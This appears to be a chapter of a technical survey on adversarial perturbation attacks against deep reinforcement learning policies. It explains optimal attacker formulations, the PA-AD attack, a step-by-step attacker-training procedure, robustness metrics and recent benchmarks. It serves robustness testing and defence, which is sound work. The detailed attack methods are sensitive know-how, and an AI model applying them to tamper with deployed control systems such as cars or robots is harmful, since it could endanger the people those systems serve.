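All the gradient attacks above treat each step of the episode as a separate problem. Suppose a car reaches a junction between a motorway and a back road. The motorway leads to a return of 10 if the car takes its exit and 0 if it misses it, while the back road leads to a return of 6. The attacker can change the car's choice at the junction and at the exit, but can do nothing on the back road.

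At the junction, the critic-based attack sends the car down the back road because its critic estimates a return of 6 there and 10 on the motorway. Robust Sarsa does the same, because its critic also estimates returns without later attacks. FGSM, PGD and maximal action difference steer the car away from its preferred action, the motorway, and the back road is the only alternative. All of these attacks result in a return of 6. The strongest attacker waits until the car has joined the motorway, then hides the exit, which reduces the return to 0.

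Sun and colleagues use small decision processes of this kind to prove that four families of step-by-step attack can miss the worst case: those that make the best action less likely, make the worst action more likely, minimise the action value, or maximise the change in the policy. The proofs don't show how far these attacks fall short of the worst case on realistic tasks, which only experiments can measure.

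### The attacker's own decision process

The equation for the worst-case value V corrects this short-sightedness by taking the minimum over all permitted observations in each state. At the exit, the minimum is 0, so the motorway is worth 0 to a car under attack. At the junction, the attacker then compares 0 with 6 and lets the car take the motorway.

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly updating V with the right-hand side of the equation always converges to the right answer. They show that each update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99, 459 updates are enough to cut the error to a hundredth of its starting size.

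For problems too large for these updates, testers rely on another result from the same paper. Once the policy is fixed, the policy and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process in which the attacker is the one who acts. The states are the true states, and the attacker's action is the observation ŝ that the policy receives. The next state follows the probabilities

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)

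and the attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's expected reward for that transition:

R̂(s, ŝ, s′) = − [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a) R(s, a, s′)] / [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a)]

If ŝ lies outside B(s), the attacker receives a penalty so large that showing ŝ is never worthwhile. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead, and the attacker shows a frame on which the policy drives on with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1. The attacker's process then moves to a collision with probability 0.9, and the attacker receives a reward of 100. Otherwise, the process continues with a reward of 0.

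The strongest attacker is the best policy in this new process. The standard theory of Markov decision processes implies that such an attacker exists and needs neither randomness nor memory, and testers can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. This result assumes that the tested policy has no memory. If it does, the true state no longer determines how the policy will respond, so Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker a network with memory when they tested such policies.

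The 2021 paper turns the result into a training procedure:

1. Freeze the tested policy and create an attacker network with random starting weights.
2. At each step, feed the true state s to the attacker network, which outputs a perturbation Δ. Clip s + Δ so that it lies in B(s).
3. Show the clipped observation to the policy, let it act, and record s, Δ, the next state and the negative of the reward.
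4. After a batch of steps, update the attacker network with a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the return stops falling, then start again with other training settings and keep the strongest attacker.

The procedure needs no gradients from the policy, so it also works on policies whose gradients are uninformative. However, it takes a lot of computing time. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 attackers for each policy, varying the learning rates and the amount of random exploration. Sun and colleagues needed 4.88 hours on one graphics card to train a single attacker of this type for the four-legged Ant robot. At that rate, 100 attackers take about 490 hours.

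Cutting back on those runs is risky because the guarantee covers only the best attacker in the new process, which training may not find. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings against an ordinary PPO policy for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot with a clean return of 4,472. Only one combination brought the return down to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. A tester who picked ten of those combinations at random would have had a less than 5% chance of including the one that worked, and would probably have concluded that the policy was robust.

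### A director and an actor

Images make the search far harder, because an attacker network for a four-frame Atari observation has to output 28,224 numbers at every step and learn from rewards alone which of them matter. Sun and colleagues avoid this with an attack called PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), which has two parts. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, reads the true state and outputs how the policy's behaviour should change. The actor, a gradient search, looks for an observation in B(s) that produces that change.

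For a policy that always takes its top-ranked action, the director simply names a target action â. The actor then solves

maximise π(â | ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | ŝ), for ŝ in B(s)

The actor tries to make the policy rank the target action above all others. At the junction, a trained director would select "motorway", the action the car would take anyway, and at the exit it would select "drive on". For a policy that draws its actions at random, the director outputs a direction in the space of action probabilities, and the actor shifts the probabilities as far as it can in that direction. For robots, the director outputs target torques, and the actor brings the policy's output as close to them as possible.

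An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses among at most 18 options instead of among all images within the budget. The gradient search finds the pixel changes, and the director only has to learn which mistakes hurt the policy later. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, combined with an exact actor, is a strongest attacker. In their analysis of policies with random actions, some strongest attacker always pushes the action probabilities as far as the budget allows in whatever direction it chooses, so searching over directions is enough. In practice, the actor is only approximate, since it used a single FGSM step against undefended policies, and the director may stop improving before it finds the best strategy.

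PA-AD also does more damage before training. Its actor pushes the policy hard in whatever direction the director chooses, so even an untrained director does about as much damage as maximal action difference, whereas an untrained attacker network produces little more than random noise. In the Walker2d trial with 216 combinations of settings, about 10% of PA-AD attackers reduced the return to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. A tester trying ten combinations at random would have had a nearly 90% chance of reaching one of those ranges. Training was also faster, taking 3.76 hours instead of 4.88 on Ant. However, PA-AD needs the policy's gradients, so it has the weaknesses of gradient search.

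The advantage is largest on Atari games. Sun and colleagues gave PA-AD and a directly trained attacker the same number of training steps against DQN policies, with these results:

| Game | Budget ε | Clean return | FGSM | Directly trained attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
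| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |

The directly trained attacker, the strongest of the earlier methods on robots, hardly lowered the return. A test using only this attacker would have passed four policies that a one-step gradient attack could severely degrade. The budgets are tiny, and on Pong ε is about a twentieth of one grey level. Rounding to an 8-bit image would therefore erase the perturbation, as it would at Huang and colleagues' smallest budget.

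Sun and colleagues attacked a RoadRunner policy that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations. Without an attack, its return was 39,102. When each pixel could change by up to three grey levels, a change that an 8-bit image can store, a 30-step PGD attack lowered the return to 9,808 and PA-AD lowered it to 1,366.

### Two robots under seven attacks

Attacks are easiest to compare when they target the same policy. Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks on a set of robot policies, and Sun and colleagues later ran PA-AD on the same policies with the same budgets. The table shows results for an ordinary PPO policy for Ant (ε = 0.15) and a Walker2d policy (ε = 0.05) trained with SA-PPO, a version of PPO meant to resist perturbed observations. Each figure is the mean return over 50 episodes.

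| Attack | Ant, ordinary PPO | Walker2d, SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,487 |
| Uniform random noise | 5,261 | 4,867 |
| Critic-based, minimising V(ŝ) | 4,934 | 4,875 |
| Snooping (attack on an imitation) | 3,668 | 3,928 |
| Maximal action difference | 1,759 | 3,668 |
| Robust Sarsa | 268 | 3,808 |
| Directly trained attacker | −872 | 2,908 |
| PA-AD | −2,580 | 1,042 |

The Ant policy keeps 93% of its clean return under random noise, 31% under maximal action difference, and less than 5% under robust Sarsa, so testing only with random noise would overstate its robustness. Under robust Sarsa, the robot nearly stops moving and earns a small positive return. The trained attacker makes it walk away from its goal, so the return becomes negative. A negative return requires a series of well-chosen mistakes, and none of the step-by-step attacks produced that result on this policy.

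The results for Walker2d were more misleading. Random noise and the critic-based attack both raised the return, and three other attacks left it above 3,600, so the policy looked robust until the trained attacker reduced the return to 2,908. That was the strongest known result when the 2021 paper appeared. With the same policy and budget, PA-AD then reduced the return to 1,042, less than a quarter of the clean return.

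PA-AD was sometimes the weaker of the two trained attacks. On an ordinary PPO policy for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the directly trained attacker lowered the return to −660, while PA-AD lowered it only to −356. On a Hopper policy that Sun and colleagues had trained against PA-AD, the directly trained attacker lowered the return to 1,529, while PA-AD left it at 2,521. The policy's training explains the Hopper result, which is a good reason to include at least one attack that was not used in training.

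PA-AD dates from 2021, so withstanding it is a minimum requirement for a policy tested today. More recent attacks suggest two additions to the test. The 2025 attack by Zhang, Duan and colleagues also chooses which inputs to alter, which matters most when all inputs share one L2 budget. Under an L-infinity budget, narrowing the search this way may still make it easier, as the temporally coupled attacks of Liang and colleagues suggest. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* uses an image-generating model to make changes that aren't limited to small norm-bounded ones.

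### Signs of a weak attack

An attack can fail because the policy is strong or because the search was poor. Of the several signs of a poor search, the clearest is a return that rises under attack. The true observation is always in B(s), so an attacker can leave it unchanged and get the clean return, which means the strongest attack can never raise the return above that. The Walker2d policy's return rose from 4,487 to 4,875 under the critic-based attack, about 40 times the statistical error of the comparison, so chance cannot explain it. The attack minimised V(ŝ), which was the wrong target, and the altered observations happened to make the robot walk better.

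Random noise also provides a check on gradient attacks, because an attack that does less damage than noise of the same size is changing the observations in the wrong directions. This happened with the ordinary PPO policy for Walker2d, where Zhang and colleagues measured a return of 3,007 under noise and 3,424 under the critic-based attack.

Testers should also record how often the gradient is zero. For maximal action difference it is zero at the starting point, and a defence can make it zero everywhere. Suppose the owner of the three-number policy rounds each input to the nearest 0.1 before multiplying by the weights. A very small change in an input then has no effect on the sum, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input as it was. The policy is still vulnerable, however. At ε = 0.06, FGSM on the unrounded policy produces the input (0.14, 0.16, 0.34), which rounds to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3)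 and gives a sum of −0.15. Rounding makes the policy look completely robust to a standard attack, but it lowers the budget the attacker needs from about 0.057 to just over 0.05. A tester can get around such a defence by computing gradients on a version of the policy without the rounding, or by training an attacker that needs no gradients.

Running the attack at a range of budgets exposes other faults in the attack. Every perturbation permitted at a small ε is also permitted at a larger one, so the worst-case return can only fall or stay level as ε grows. If the measured return rises, the search at the larger budget fell short, because the attacker could have reused the perturbations from the smaller one. When ε covers the whole range of every input, the attacker can show the policy the same blank frame at every step. The tester can measure the return under this attack in a few minutes, without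 any search. If another attack with an unlimited budget leaves the return higher, that attack has a fault, however robust the policy is.

More computation should eventually stop making an attack stronger. Zhang and colleagues attacked their most robust Atari policies with 10 steps of PGD and then with 50, and the returns fell no further. This suggests that 10 steps were enough, but it doesn't test whether the attack was pushing the policy towards a damaging action, since 50 steps towards a harmless action do no more damage than 10. If the return is still falling when the tester runs out of time, the lowest return so far is not the worst case.

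Testing with a single attack is not enough, even if that attack is the strongest on average. On one Walker2d policy with memory, robust Sarsa lowered the return to 3,239, while the directly trained attacker lowered it only to 3,663. Testing an attack with a single group of settings is not enough either, as the 216 combinations showed. A test report should therefore list every attack, the number of settings tried for each, the result of each attack, and the lowest result overall.

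Sometimes every attack fails because the policy is robust at that budget. Sun and colleagues ran five attacks and random noise on a defended policy for the Atari game BankHeist, with a budget of one grey level. The clean return was 1,237, and no attack brought it below 1,233. Separate evidence also pointed to robustness, since the policy's developers could prove for over 98% of its decisions that no perturbation within the budget would change the action.

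## Turning attack results into a measure of robustness

A tester who runs seven attacks on a policy gets seven average returns, and many more after repeating the attacks at several budgets. A metric condenses these results into one number for comparing policies. Two sensible metrics can rank the same two policies in opposite orders, so a claim that one policy is "more robust" depends on the metric as well as the threat model.

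### Attacked return and the share of clean return kept

The most direct metric is the attacked return under the best of several attacks:

R_low = min over attacks k of (1/N) Σᵢ Rₖ,ᵢ

Here Rₖ,ᵢ is the return in episode i under attack k, and N is the number of episodes per attack. R_low is only as reliable as the attacks used to compute it. The ratio R_low / R_clean is the share of the clean return that the policy keeps under attack.

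The two metrics give conflicting results for the HalfCheetah policies that Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested with six attacks at ε = 0.15. SA-PPO penalises the policy during training for changing its actions when the observation changes slightly. ATLA-PPO trains the policy alongside an attacker, and the version in the table also has memory and a penalty like SA-PPO's.

| Policy | Clean return | Lowest attacked return | Share kept |
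|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −9% |
| SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,028 | 83% |
| ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 4,806 | 78% |

SA-PPO keeps a larger share of its clean return under attack, but ATLA-PPO earns 1,778 more. SA-PPO's share is high largely because its clean return is low. Even without an attack, SA-PPO earns less than ATLA-PPO does under the strongest of the six attacks, so on these figures ATLA-PPO is the better choice. The share is more useful to someone who has already committed to a policy and wants to know how much of its return an attack would remove.

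The share also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. A Pong policy whose return falls from 21 to 0 keeps 0% of its return, although 0 is a drawn game and the worst possible score is −21. Testers can avoid both problems by scoring every policy as (R_low − R_floor) / (R_ref − R_floor), with the same floor and reference return for all policies. With a floor of 0 and ordinary PPO's clean return as the reference, SA-PPO scores 43% and ATLA-PPO 68%.

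Both metrics change when someone finds a better attack. The lowest return for SA-PPO came from the trained attacker, but the lowest for ATLA-PPO came from robust Sarsa. If the trained attacker had been the only attack, ATLA-PPO would have kept 5,058, or 82%, and the two policies' shares would have been almost equal. Sun and colleagues later ran PA-AD on both policies, which lowered SA-PPO to 2,512 and ATLA-PPO to 2,576 and shrank the gap between them from 1,778 to 64.

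Sun and colleagues also average each policy's return over five attacks, including random noise, and mark the policy with the highest average as the most robust. SA-PPO averages 3,213 and ATLA-PPO averages 4,879, which hides how close the two are under PA-AD. On Ant, ATLA-PPO averages 3,745 but returns 220 under PA-AD. An average over attacks measures a policy's return against an attacker who picks a method at random, and a tester can raise it by adding another weak attack.

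### Results over a range of budgets

The smallest budget that causes failure tells an owner how much tampering the policy can take:

ε_fail = min { ε : R_low(ε) < R_min }

R_min is the lowest return the owner would accept. The measured ε_fail can be too high, because a better attack might cause failure at a smaller budget. Testers also try only a few budgets, so they should report an interval, such as "between 0.10 and 0.15".

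Another approach is to plot attacked return against ε and measure the area under the curve (AUC). With budgets ε₀ to ε_K, the trapezoidal rule gives

AUC = Σₖ ½ [R(εₖ) + R(εₖ₊₁)] (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ)

Dividing the area under the curve by (ε_K − ε₀) × C gives a normalised AUC. The constant C can be each policy's clean return or one fixed number for all policies. The result is an average that gives equal weight to every budget from ε₀ to ε_K. Threat models usually specify one budget, and two policies with similar areas can perform very differently at that budget.

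The following figures are invented to show two curves that cross:

| Budget ε | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, attacked return | 100 | 95 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Policy B, attacked return | 80 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Policy A does better at an attack budget of 0.05, and policy B does better at 0.10. With C = 100 for both, B has the higher normalised AUC up to 0.20, at 0.675 against 0.575 for A. If the tester stops at 0.10, A scores higher, at 0.875 against 0.75. If the tester stops at 0.10 but divides by each policy's own clean return instead of C, B scores higher again, at 0.94 against 0.875. Ranking the policies by smallest failing budget is no more stable, because the order depends on the return the owner needs. If the owner needs 55, A fails at a smaller budget than B, and if the owner needs 78, B fails at a smaller budget than A.

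The curves of real policies cross too. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports scores for a DQN policy and an A3C policy trained on RoadRunner with RADIAL, a method for making policies resist perturbations. Under ten-step PGD at one grey level, the DQN policy scored 44,445 and the A3C policy 31,960. At five grey levels, the DQN policy fell to 23,820, while the A3C policy still scored 31,545. The DQN policy has the larger area under its curve over that range, but someone who expects changes of five grey levels should prefer the A3C policy. A report should therefore include the curve itself.

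### Bad episodes behind a good average

All the metrics above use average returns, which can hide rare disasters. Two metrics look at the worst episodes instead. Sort the N returns from lowest to highest, R₍₁₎ to R₍N₎, and choose a fraction α, such as 10%. The worst-percentile return is R₍αN₎, the value that a fraction α of episodes fall at or below. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the returns up to that point:

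CVaR_α = (1/αN) Σ R₍ᵢ₎, for i from 1 to αN

Suppose a car under attack earns 100 in 95 of 100 episodes and crashes in the other five, earning −100 in each. Its average return is 90. Its 10th-percentile return is 100, which does not reflect the crashes. The CVaR at 10% is the average return over the worst ten episodes, which are five crashes and five good episodes, so it is 0. The CVaR at 5% covers only the crashes and is −100.

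Two HalfCheetah policies had almost equal average returns under the PA-AD attack, but the standard deviation between episodes was 16 for SA-PPO and 1,548 for ATLA-PPO. If returns were normally distributed, the CVaR at 10% (the average return over the worst 10% of episodes) would be about 2,480 for SA-PPO and −140 for ATLA-PPO. These figures are rough because returns under attack often aren't normally distributed. Still, an owner who can't tolerate a single very bad run would have reason to prefer SA-PPO.

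Tail metrics need many episodes, because with only 50, the CVaR at 10% is the average of the five lowest returns. Most attackers are trained to lower the average return, so one trained to lower returns in the worst episodes might produce a lower CVaR than the one measured.

Many tasks should be judged by success and safety rather than return. The task success rate is the fraction of the N episodes that succeed, and the safety-violation rate is the fraction with at least one violation, such as a collision. Testers should report both, because a car that never moves has no collisions but also no successes. If the violation rate is zero, they should also report the number of episodes. After 50 episodes without a collision, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 collision-free episodes. The attack also has to target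 the outcome being measured. An attack that minimises return may just slow the car down, and one that rewards the attacker for collisions could find many more.

### Changed actions and the greedy worst case

The action deviation rate is the fraction of steps at which the altered observation changes the policy's action:

ADR = (1/T) × number of steps t with π(ŝₜ) ≠ π(sₜ)

T is the number of steps, and the tester compares the two actions at each true state of the attacked episode. For robots with continuous actions, the tester uses the average distance between the two actions instead of the rate. The rate helps to diagnose an attack that hasn't lowered the return. A rate near zero means the attack isn't changing the policy's actions, while a high rate means it is changing actions that have little effect on the return.

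The share of actions that an attack changes is a weak measure of robustness, because some changed actions lower the score much more than others. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with a related figure, the share of decisions for which they could prove that no perturbation within one grey level changes the action. Their A3C policy for Pong had a proved share of only 76%, yet it scored the maximum of 21 in their worst-case test. On Freeway, an SA-DQN policy (DQN with a training penalty similar to SA-PPO's) had a proved share of 100% and scored 30, while a RADIAL policy with a slightly lower share scored 33.

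Their worst-case test is the greedy worst-case reward (GWC). It avoids searching for perturbations by calculating a lower and an upper bound on the network's estimate for each action, valid for every observation in B(s). An action counts as possible if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound:

Γ(s) = { i : upperᵢ ≥ maxⱼ lowerⱼ }

At each step, the tester takes the action in Γ(s) with the lowest network rating on the true observation. The GWC is the total reward at the end of the episode. Suppose the network's ratings are 10 for "left" (bounds 8 and 12), 9 for "right" (bounds 7 and 11) and 2 for "stop" (bounds 1 and 5). The highest lower bound is 8, and the upper bound for "stop" is only 5, so an attacker might be able to cause "left" or "right" but not "stop". The tester takes "right" because its rating is lower than that of "left".

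GWC can be too low because the bounds are usually loose, so Γ(s) may contain actions that no permitted perturbation can trigger. It can also be too high because it chooses actions greedily. At the junction described earlier, it would follow the back road to a return of 6 without following the motorway, which leads to 0. The method also relies on the network's own estimates and works only when the policy chooses from a list of actions.

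To measure the effect of the greedy choice, Oikarinen and colleagues compared GWC with a search through every possible sequence of actions in Γ. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so they limited the comparison to reaching the first reward within 80 steps of Freeway. At three of five budgets, the two methods agreed in every episode. At the other two, they agreed in 37 of 40 episodes, and GWC overestimated the worst-case reward in the other three. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence about long games, in which early choices can have much later consequences.

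GWC is most useful alongside an ordinary attack. On RoadRunner, an SA-DQN policy scored 44,300 under PGD at one grey level, but its GWC at the same budget was 0. Either PGD missed strong attacks or the bounds used to compute GWC were too loose, and the true worst case could lie anywhere between the two numbers. The RADIAL DQN policy scored 44,445 under PGD on the same game and had a GWC of 45,770, and this close agreement is a much better reason for confidence. A certified lower bound removes the doubt by proving that no permitted attack can push the return below it.

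### Regret

Some attacks would defeat any policy. Regret accounts for this by comparing the tested policy with the best possible policy under the same attack ν:

Regret(π, ν) = max over π′ of R(π′, ν) − R(π, ν)

In the three-state ring from the first section, the policy that is best without an attack earns 100, but the attacker's false reports cut that to 0. A policy designed for these reports could reverse the responses and earn 100, so the first policy's regret is 100. The random policy has a regret of 50 even though the attack doesn't lower its value, so regret can reveal that a policy is stable only because it is mediocre.

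A policy with low regret can also be dangerous. If an attacker erases a pedestrian from the frame without a trace, even the best policy may drive on, so the regret can be zero even though the car hits the pedestrian. In realistic tasks nobody knows the best possible return under attack, so testers would have to use the return of the best policy they have trained, and the measured regret would grow whenever someone trained a better one. "Regret" is also sometimes used for a different quantity, the difference between a policy's clean and attacked returns.

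### How many policies, episodes and attackers

Each of these metrics is estimated from a sample, so repeating the test would give a different number. The important variation is between training runs, between episodes and between attackers.

The random seed of a training run sets the network's starting weights and the random choices made during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained ten HalfCheetah policies with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed, and split them into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups' averages (p = 0.0016). If the groups had been labeled as two different algorithms, readers would have concluded that one was better.

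Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each method. They attacked every policy with random noise, the critic-based attack, maximal action difference and robust Sarsa, and ranked the policies by their lowest return across these attacks. They then trained attackers against only the median policy. Reporting the median instead of the best prevents one lucky training run from representing the method. They probably used only one policy to save computation, since training 100 to 200 attackers for each of 21 policies would mean at least 2,100 attackers per method.

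The policy this procedure selects, the median under four weaker attacks, may not be the median under a trained attacker. The figure after the ± sign in their results, as in 4,806 ± 603, is the standard deviation between episodes of that one policy, so it doesn't reflect the other 20. Results also depend on the stage of training. Their Hopper policy scored 3,181 under robust Sarsa at 80% of training and 2,244 at the end, so a team that picked the best checkpoint could report a much better result.

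Variation between training runs matters for a claim about a training method, but a company testing the one policy it will install needs to measure only the variation between episodes and attackers.

Variation between episodes is the easiest to reduce, because the standard error of an average over N episodes is the standard deviation divided by √N. For ATLA-PPO under PA-AD it is 1,548/√50, or about 219, so its lead of 64 over SA-PPO could easily be chance. The earlier lead of 1,778 was far larger than its standard error of about 85. Even clean returns vary between tests. Zhang and colleagues report 6,157 in one place and 6,300 in another for what appears to be the same HalfCheetah policy.

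The number of training runs needed to detect a true difference Δ between two methods is roughly

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 (σ/Δ)²

for each method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), σ is about 5 percentage points, so a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain about 99. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. By the same formula, 21 runs per method can detect a difference of about 0.9σ, while three can detect only differences above 2.3σ, and with so few runs even that is optimistic.

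Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, give guidelines for choosing this number with two common tests, the t-test and the bootstrap. They warn that the error rates become inaccurate when the data violate the tests' assumptions. This is a risk with returns measured under attack, which can form two clusters, one for episodes in which the robot falls and one for those in which it stays up.

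Attackers need different treatment because the tester wants the strongest one, not the average. Picking the attacker with the lowest of many noisy results tends to make it look stronger than it is. Suppose each of 200 attackers lowers the policy's mean return to 3,000, with a standard deviation of 500 between episodes. After 50 episodes each, the lowest average will typically be about 2,800, purely by chance. The tester should therefore select the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and measure its effect on a new set. When comparing two policies, the tester should also try the same number of attackers on each, since trying more attackers tends to produce a lower minimum return.

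### RoAd-RL: many filters, weak attacks

Two benchmarks from June 2026 use the normalised AUC as their main metric. In one of them, *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) provide a software library and results for two simulated tasks. In LunarLander the policy observes eight numbers and lands a spacecraft, and in Highway it observes 25 and drives in traffic. They trained one policy per task with each of DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which suits continuous actions. They tested these six policies under every combination of four attack settings and eight defence settings, which makes 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 40 episodes with each of three seeds at each of five budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

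The four settings were no attack, FGSM, PGD and a method that changes only the most influential inputs. The defences were filters that process each observation before the policy receives it. The table gives some of the results, scaled so that 1 is the level of the unfiltered policy under no attack.

| Policy and attack | No filter | Moving average | Rounding | Outlier clipping | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
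| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.85 | −0.63 |
| LunarLander PPO, FGSM | 1.28 | 0.83 | 1.51 | −16.6 | −11.7 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Several filters did more harm than the attacks. The clearest case is SAC on Highway, where PGD had no effect on the unfiltered policy, but the moving average removed almost half the return and the detector removed over 80%. The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it accepted, and a policy that acts on old readings while the situation is changing quickly may fail without any attacker. A moving average of three observations was the most reliable filter on LunarLander, so results from one task don't transfer to the other.

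A ratio can mislead when its denominator is a poor score, as in the PPO row for LunarLander. Mohan and colleagues point out that this policy was close to a random baseline even without an attack, and that its values above 1 do not indicate robustness. On Highway, the PPO policy scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and every filter in the results table, as would a policy that always took the same action regardless of what it observed.

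The benchmark is better evidence about filters than about robustness. It includes no trained attacker, and its attacks are not adaptive because they compute gradients on the policy without accounting for the filter. On LunarLander, PGD did less damage to the DQN policy than FGSM, although PGD could have used the same perturbations, which suggests that PGD searched poorly. The budgets also differ between algorithms, because the library applies an L-infinity limit to policies with discrete actions and an L2 limit to those with continuous actions. At the same ε, an attack on the Highway DQN policy can change the observation up to five times as much, measured in L2, as an attack on the SAC policy. The three seeds vary the episodes but not the training, so the results describe six particular policies.

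### ARB4WM: attacks on parts of a world model

Some policies contain a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment will develop. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such systems from the Dreamer family. Each compresses camera frames into an internal state that it carries from step to step as memory. During training, each system practises on episodes predicted by its world model. The benchmark covers ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, scored by success rate, and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, scored from 0 to 1,000.

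The attacks use FGSM or ten-step PGD on the camera frames, with five different objectives:

- move the action probabilities away from those for the true frame (policy divergence);
- make the choice of action as random as possible (policy entropy);
- lower the critic's estimate of the state's value (value suppression);
- move the internal state away from its unattacked counterpart (latent drift);
- make the state inferred from the current frame disagree with the state the model predicted (dynamics consistency).

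For each of the 80 pairs of system and task, Zhang, Tan and colleagues found which objective produced the lowest normalised AUC. Value suppression was strongest in 32 pairs, policy entropy in 28 and policy divergence in 12. The two objectives aimed at the world model, latent drift and dynamics consistency, were strongest in only four each, but both did far more damage than random noise. For R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four systems on average, the control-suite scores were 0.82 under noise, 0.42 under dynamics consistency, 0.39 under latent drift and 0.35 under value suppression. A test that used only policy divergence, the closest of the five objectives to maximal action difference, would have missed the strongest attack in 68 of the 80 pairs.

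The benchmark's averages make the systems look somewhat safer than this. R2-Dreamer's average on the control suite is 0.45 when the random noise is included, but 0.38 over the five attacks alone.

The attack objectives help locate weaknesses, but they don't prove which part failed. A Dreamer system doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so a low value estimate can't cause a bad action by itself. The altered frame must cause bad actions by changing the internal state that the critic and the policy share. The success of value suppression is therefore stronger evidence that this shared state is easy to corrupt in harmful directions than that the critic is faulty.

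The timing experiments, on four control-suite tasks, are similarly ambiguous. R2-Dreamer's average score, again including noise, was 0.58 when the attacker altered every frame, 0.75 when the attack covered only the first half of the episode and 0.81 when it covered only the second half. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the difference between the halves to corrupted memory that outlasts the attack. An early attack can also leave the robot in a bad physical position, which would hurt a policy without memory too. A tester could separate the two explanations by restoring the internal state at the midpoint and measuring how much of the loss remains. Altering every second frame gave 0.77 and every fourth 0.94, so regular clean frames seem to let the system recover.

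ARB4WM also introduces two metrics for filters. Defence recovery is the fraction of the damage that a filter undoes:

Rec = (R_defended − R_attacked) / (R_clean − R_attacked)

The adaptive gap is the recovery against an attacker who ignores the filter minus the recovery against one who takes it into account. Suppose an attack lowers a score from 900 to 300, and a filter brings it back to 600. The filter restores 300 of the 600 lost points, so the recovery is 0.5. If an adaptive attack then lowers the filtered score to 360, the recovery is 0.1 and the gap is 0.4. JPEG compression and median filtering had the highest recovery in the benchmark, but lost much of it under adaptive attacks. Added random noise had a small gap only because it recovered little, so the gap can't be interpreted without the recovery. The recovery is itself meaningless when an attack does almost no damage, because it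 is calculated by dividing by the points lost.

### The numbers a report should give

Readers can use the following numbers to calculate most of the other metrics and check whether the conclusion depends on which metric is chosen.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Clean return, with its standard deviation and the number of episodes | A high share kept can come from a poor policy |
| Attacked return for every attack at the budget in the threat model, with the lowest measured again on new episodes | An average over attacks hides the strongest one |
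| Lowest attacked return at several budgets, including one at which the policy fails | Curves can cross, and an attack that never causes failure may be faulty |
| CVaR at a stated fraction, with and without the attack | Two policies with equal averages can differ greatly in their worst episodes |
| Success and safety-violation rates, with and without the attack | The return may not reflect the harm the owner cares about |
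| Number of policies trained, and the rule for choosing the one tested | The best of 21 runs says little about the method |
| Number of attackers and settings tried against each policy | A short search leaves the return too high |
| For a filter: results without an attack, under an ordinary attack and under an adaptive one | The filter itself may do the damage, or protect only against attackers who ignore it |

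## Training policies that resist perturbed observations

If a policy fails under attack, its developers can train it differently or process its observations before the policy receives them. Tests of either defence are convincing only if they include adaptive attacks, which usually means training new attackers against the finished policy with the defence switched on.

### Why adding attacked observations often fails

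Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, trains the network on perturbed images with their correct labels. In 2017, Behzadan and Munir adapted it to DQN policies, which learn from a replay buffer of past steps. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, they periodically added to the buffer observations perturbed to maximise the temporal-difference error. This error is the gap between the network's estimate of an action's return and the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step.

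On Pong, this raised the return under attack from −21 to −5, still a clear defeat. Zhang and colleagues tried the method again in 2020, attacking half of the training frames and testing with ten-step PGD at one grey level. Their Pong policy scored −21 under attack, no better than an ordinary DQN policy, and 10 without an attack, compared with 21 for the ordinary policy. On BankHeist, the adversarially trained policy scored 9 under attack, compared with 56 for the ordinary one. On simulated robots, the method largely prevented learning. An ordinary PPO policy for Hopper earned 3,168 without an attack, but one trained with half of its steps attacked earned 174, and one trained with every step attacked earned 6.

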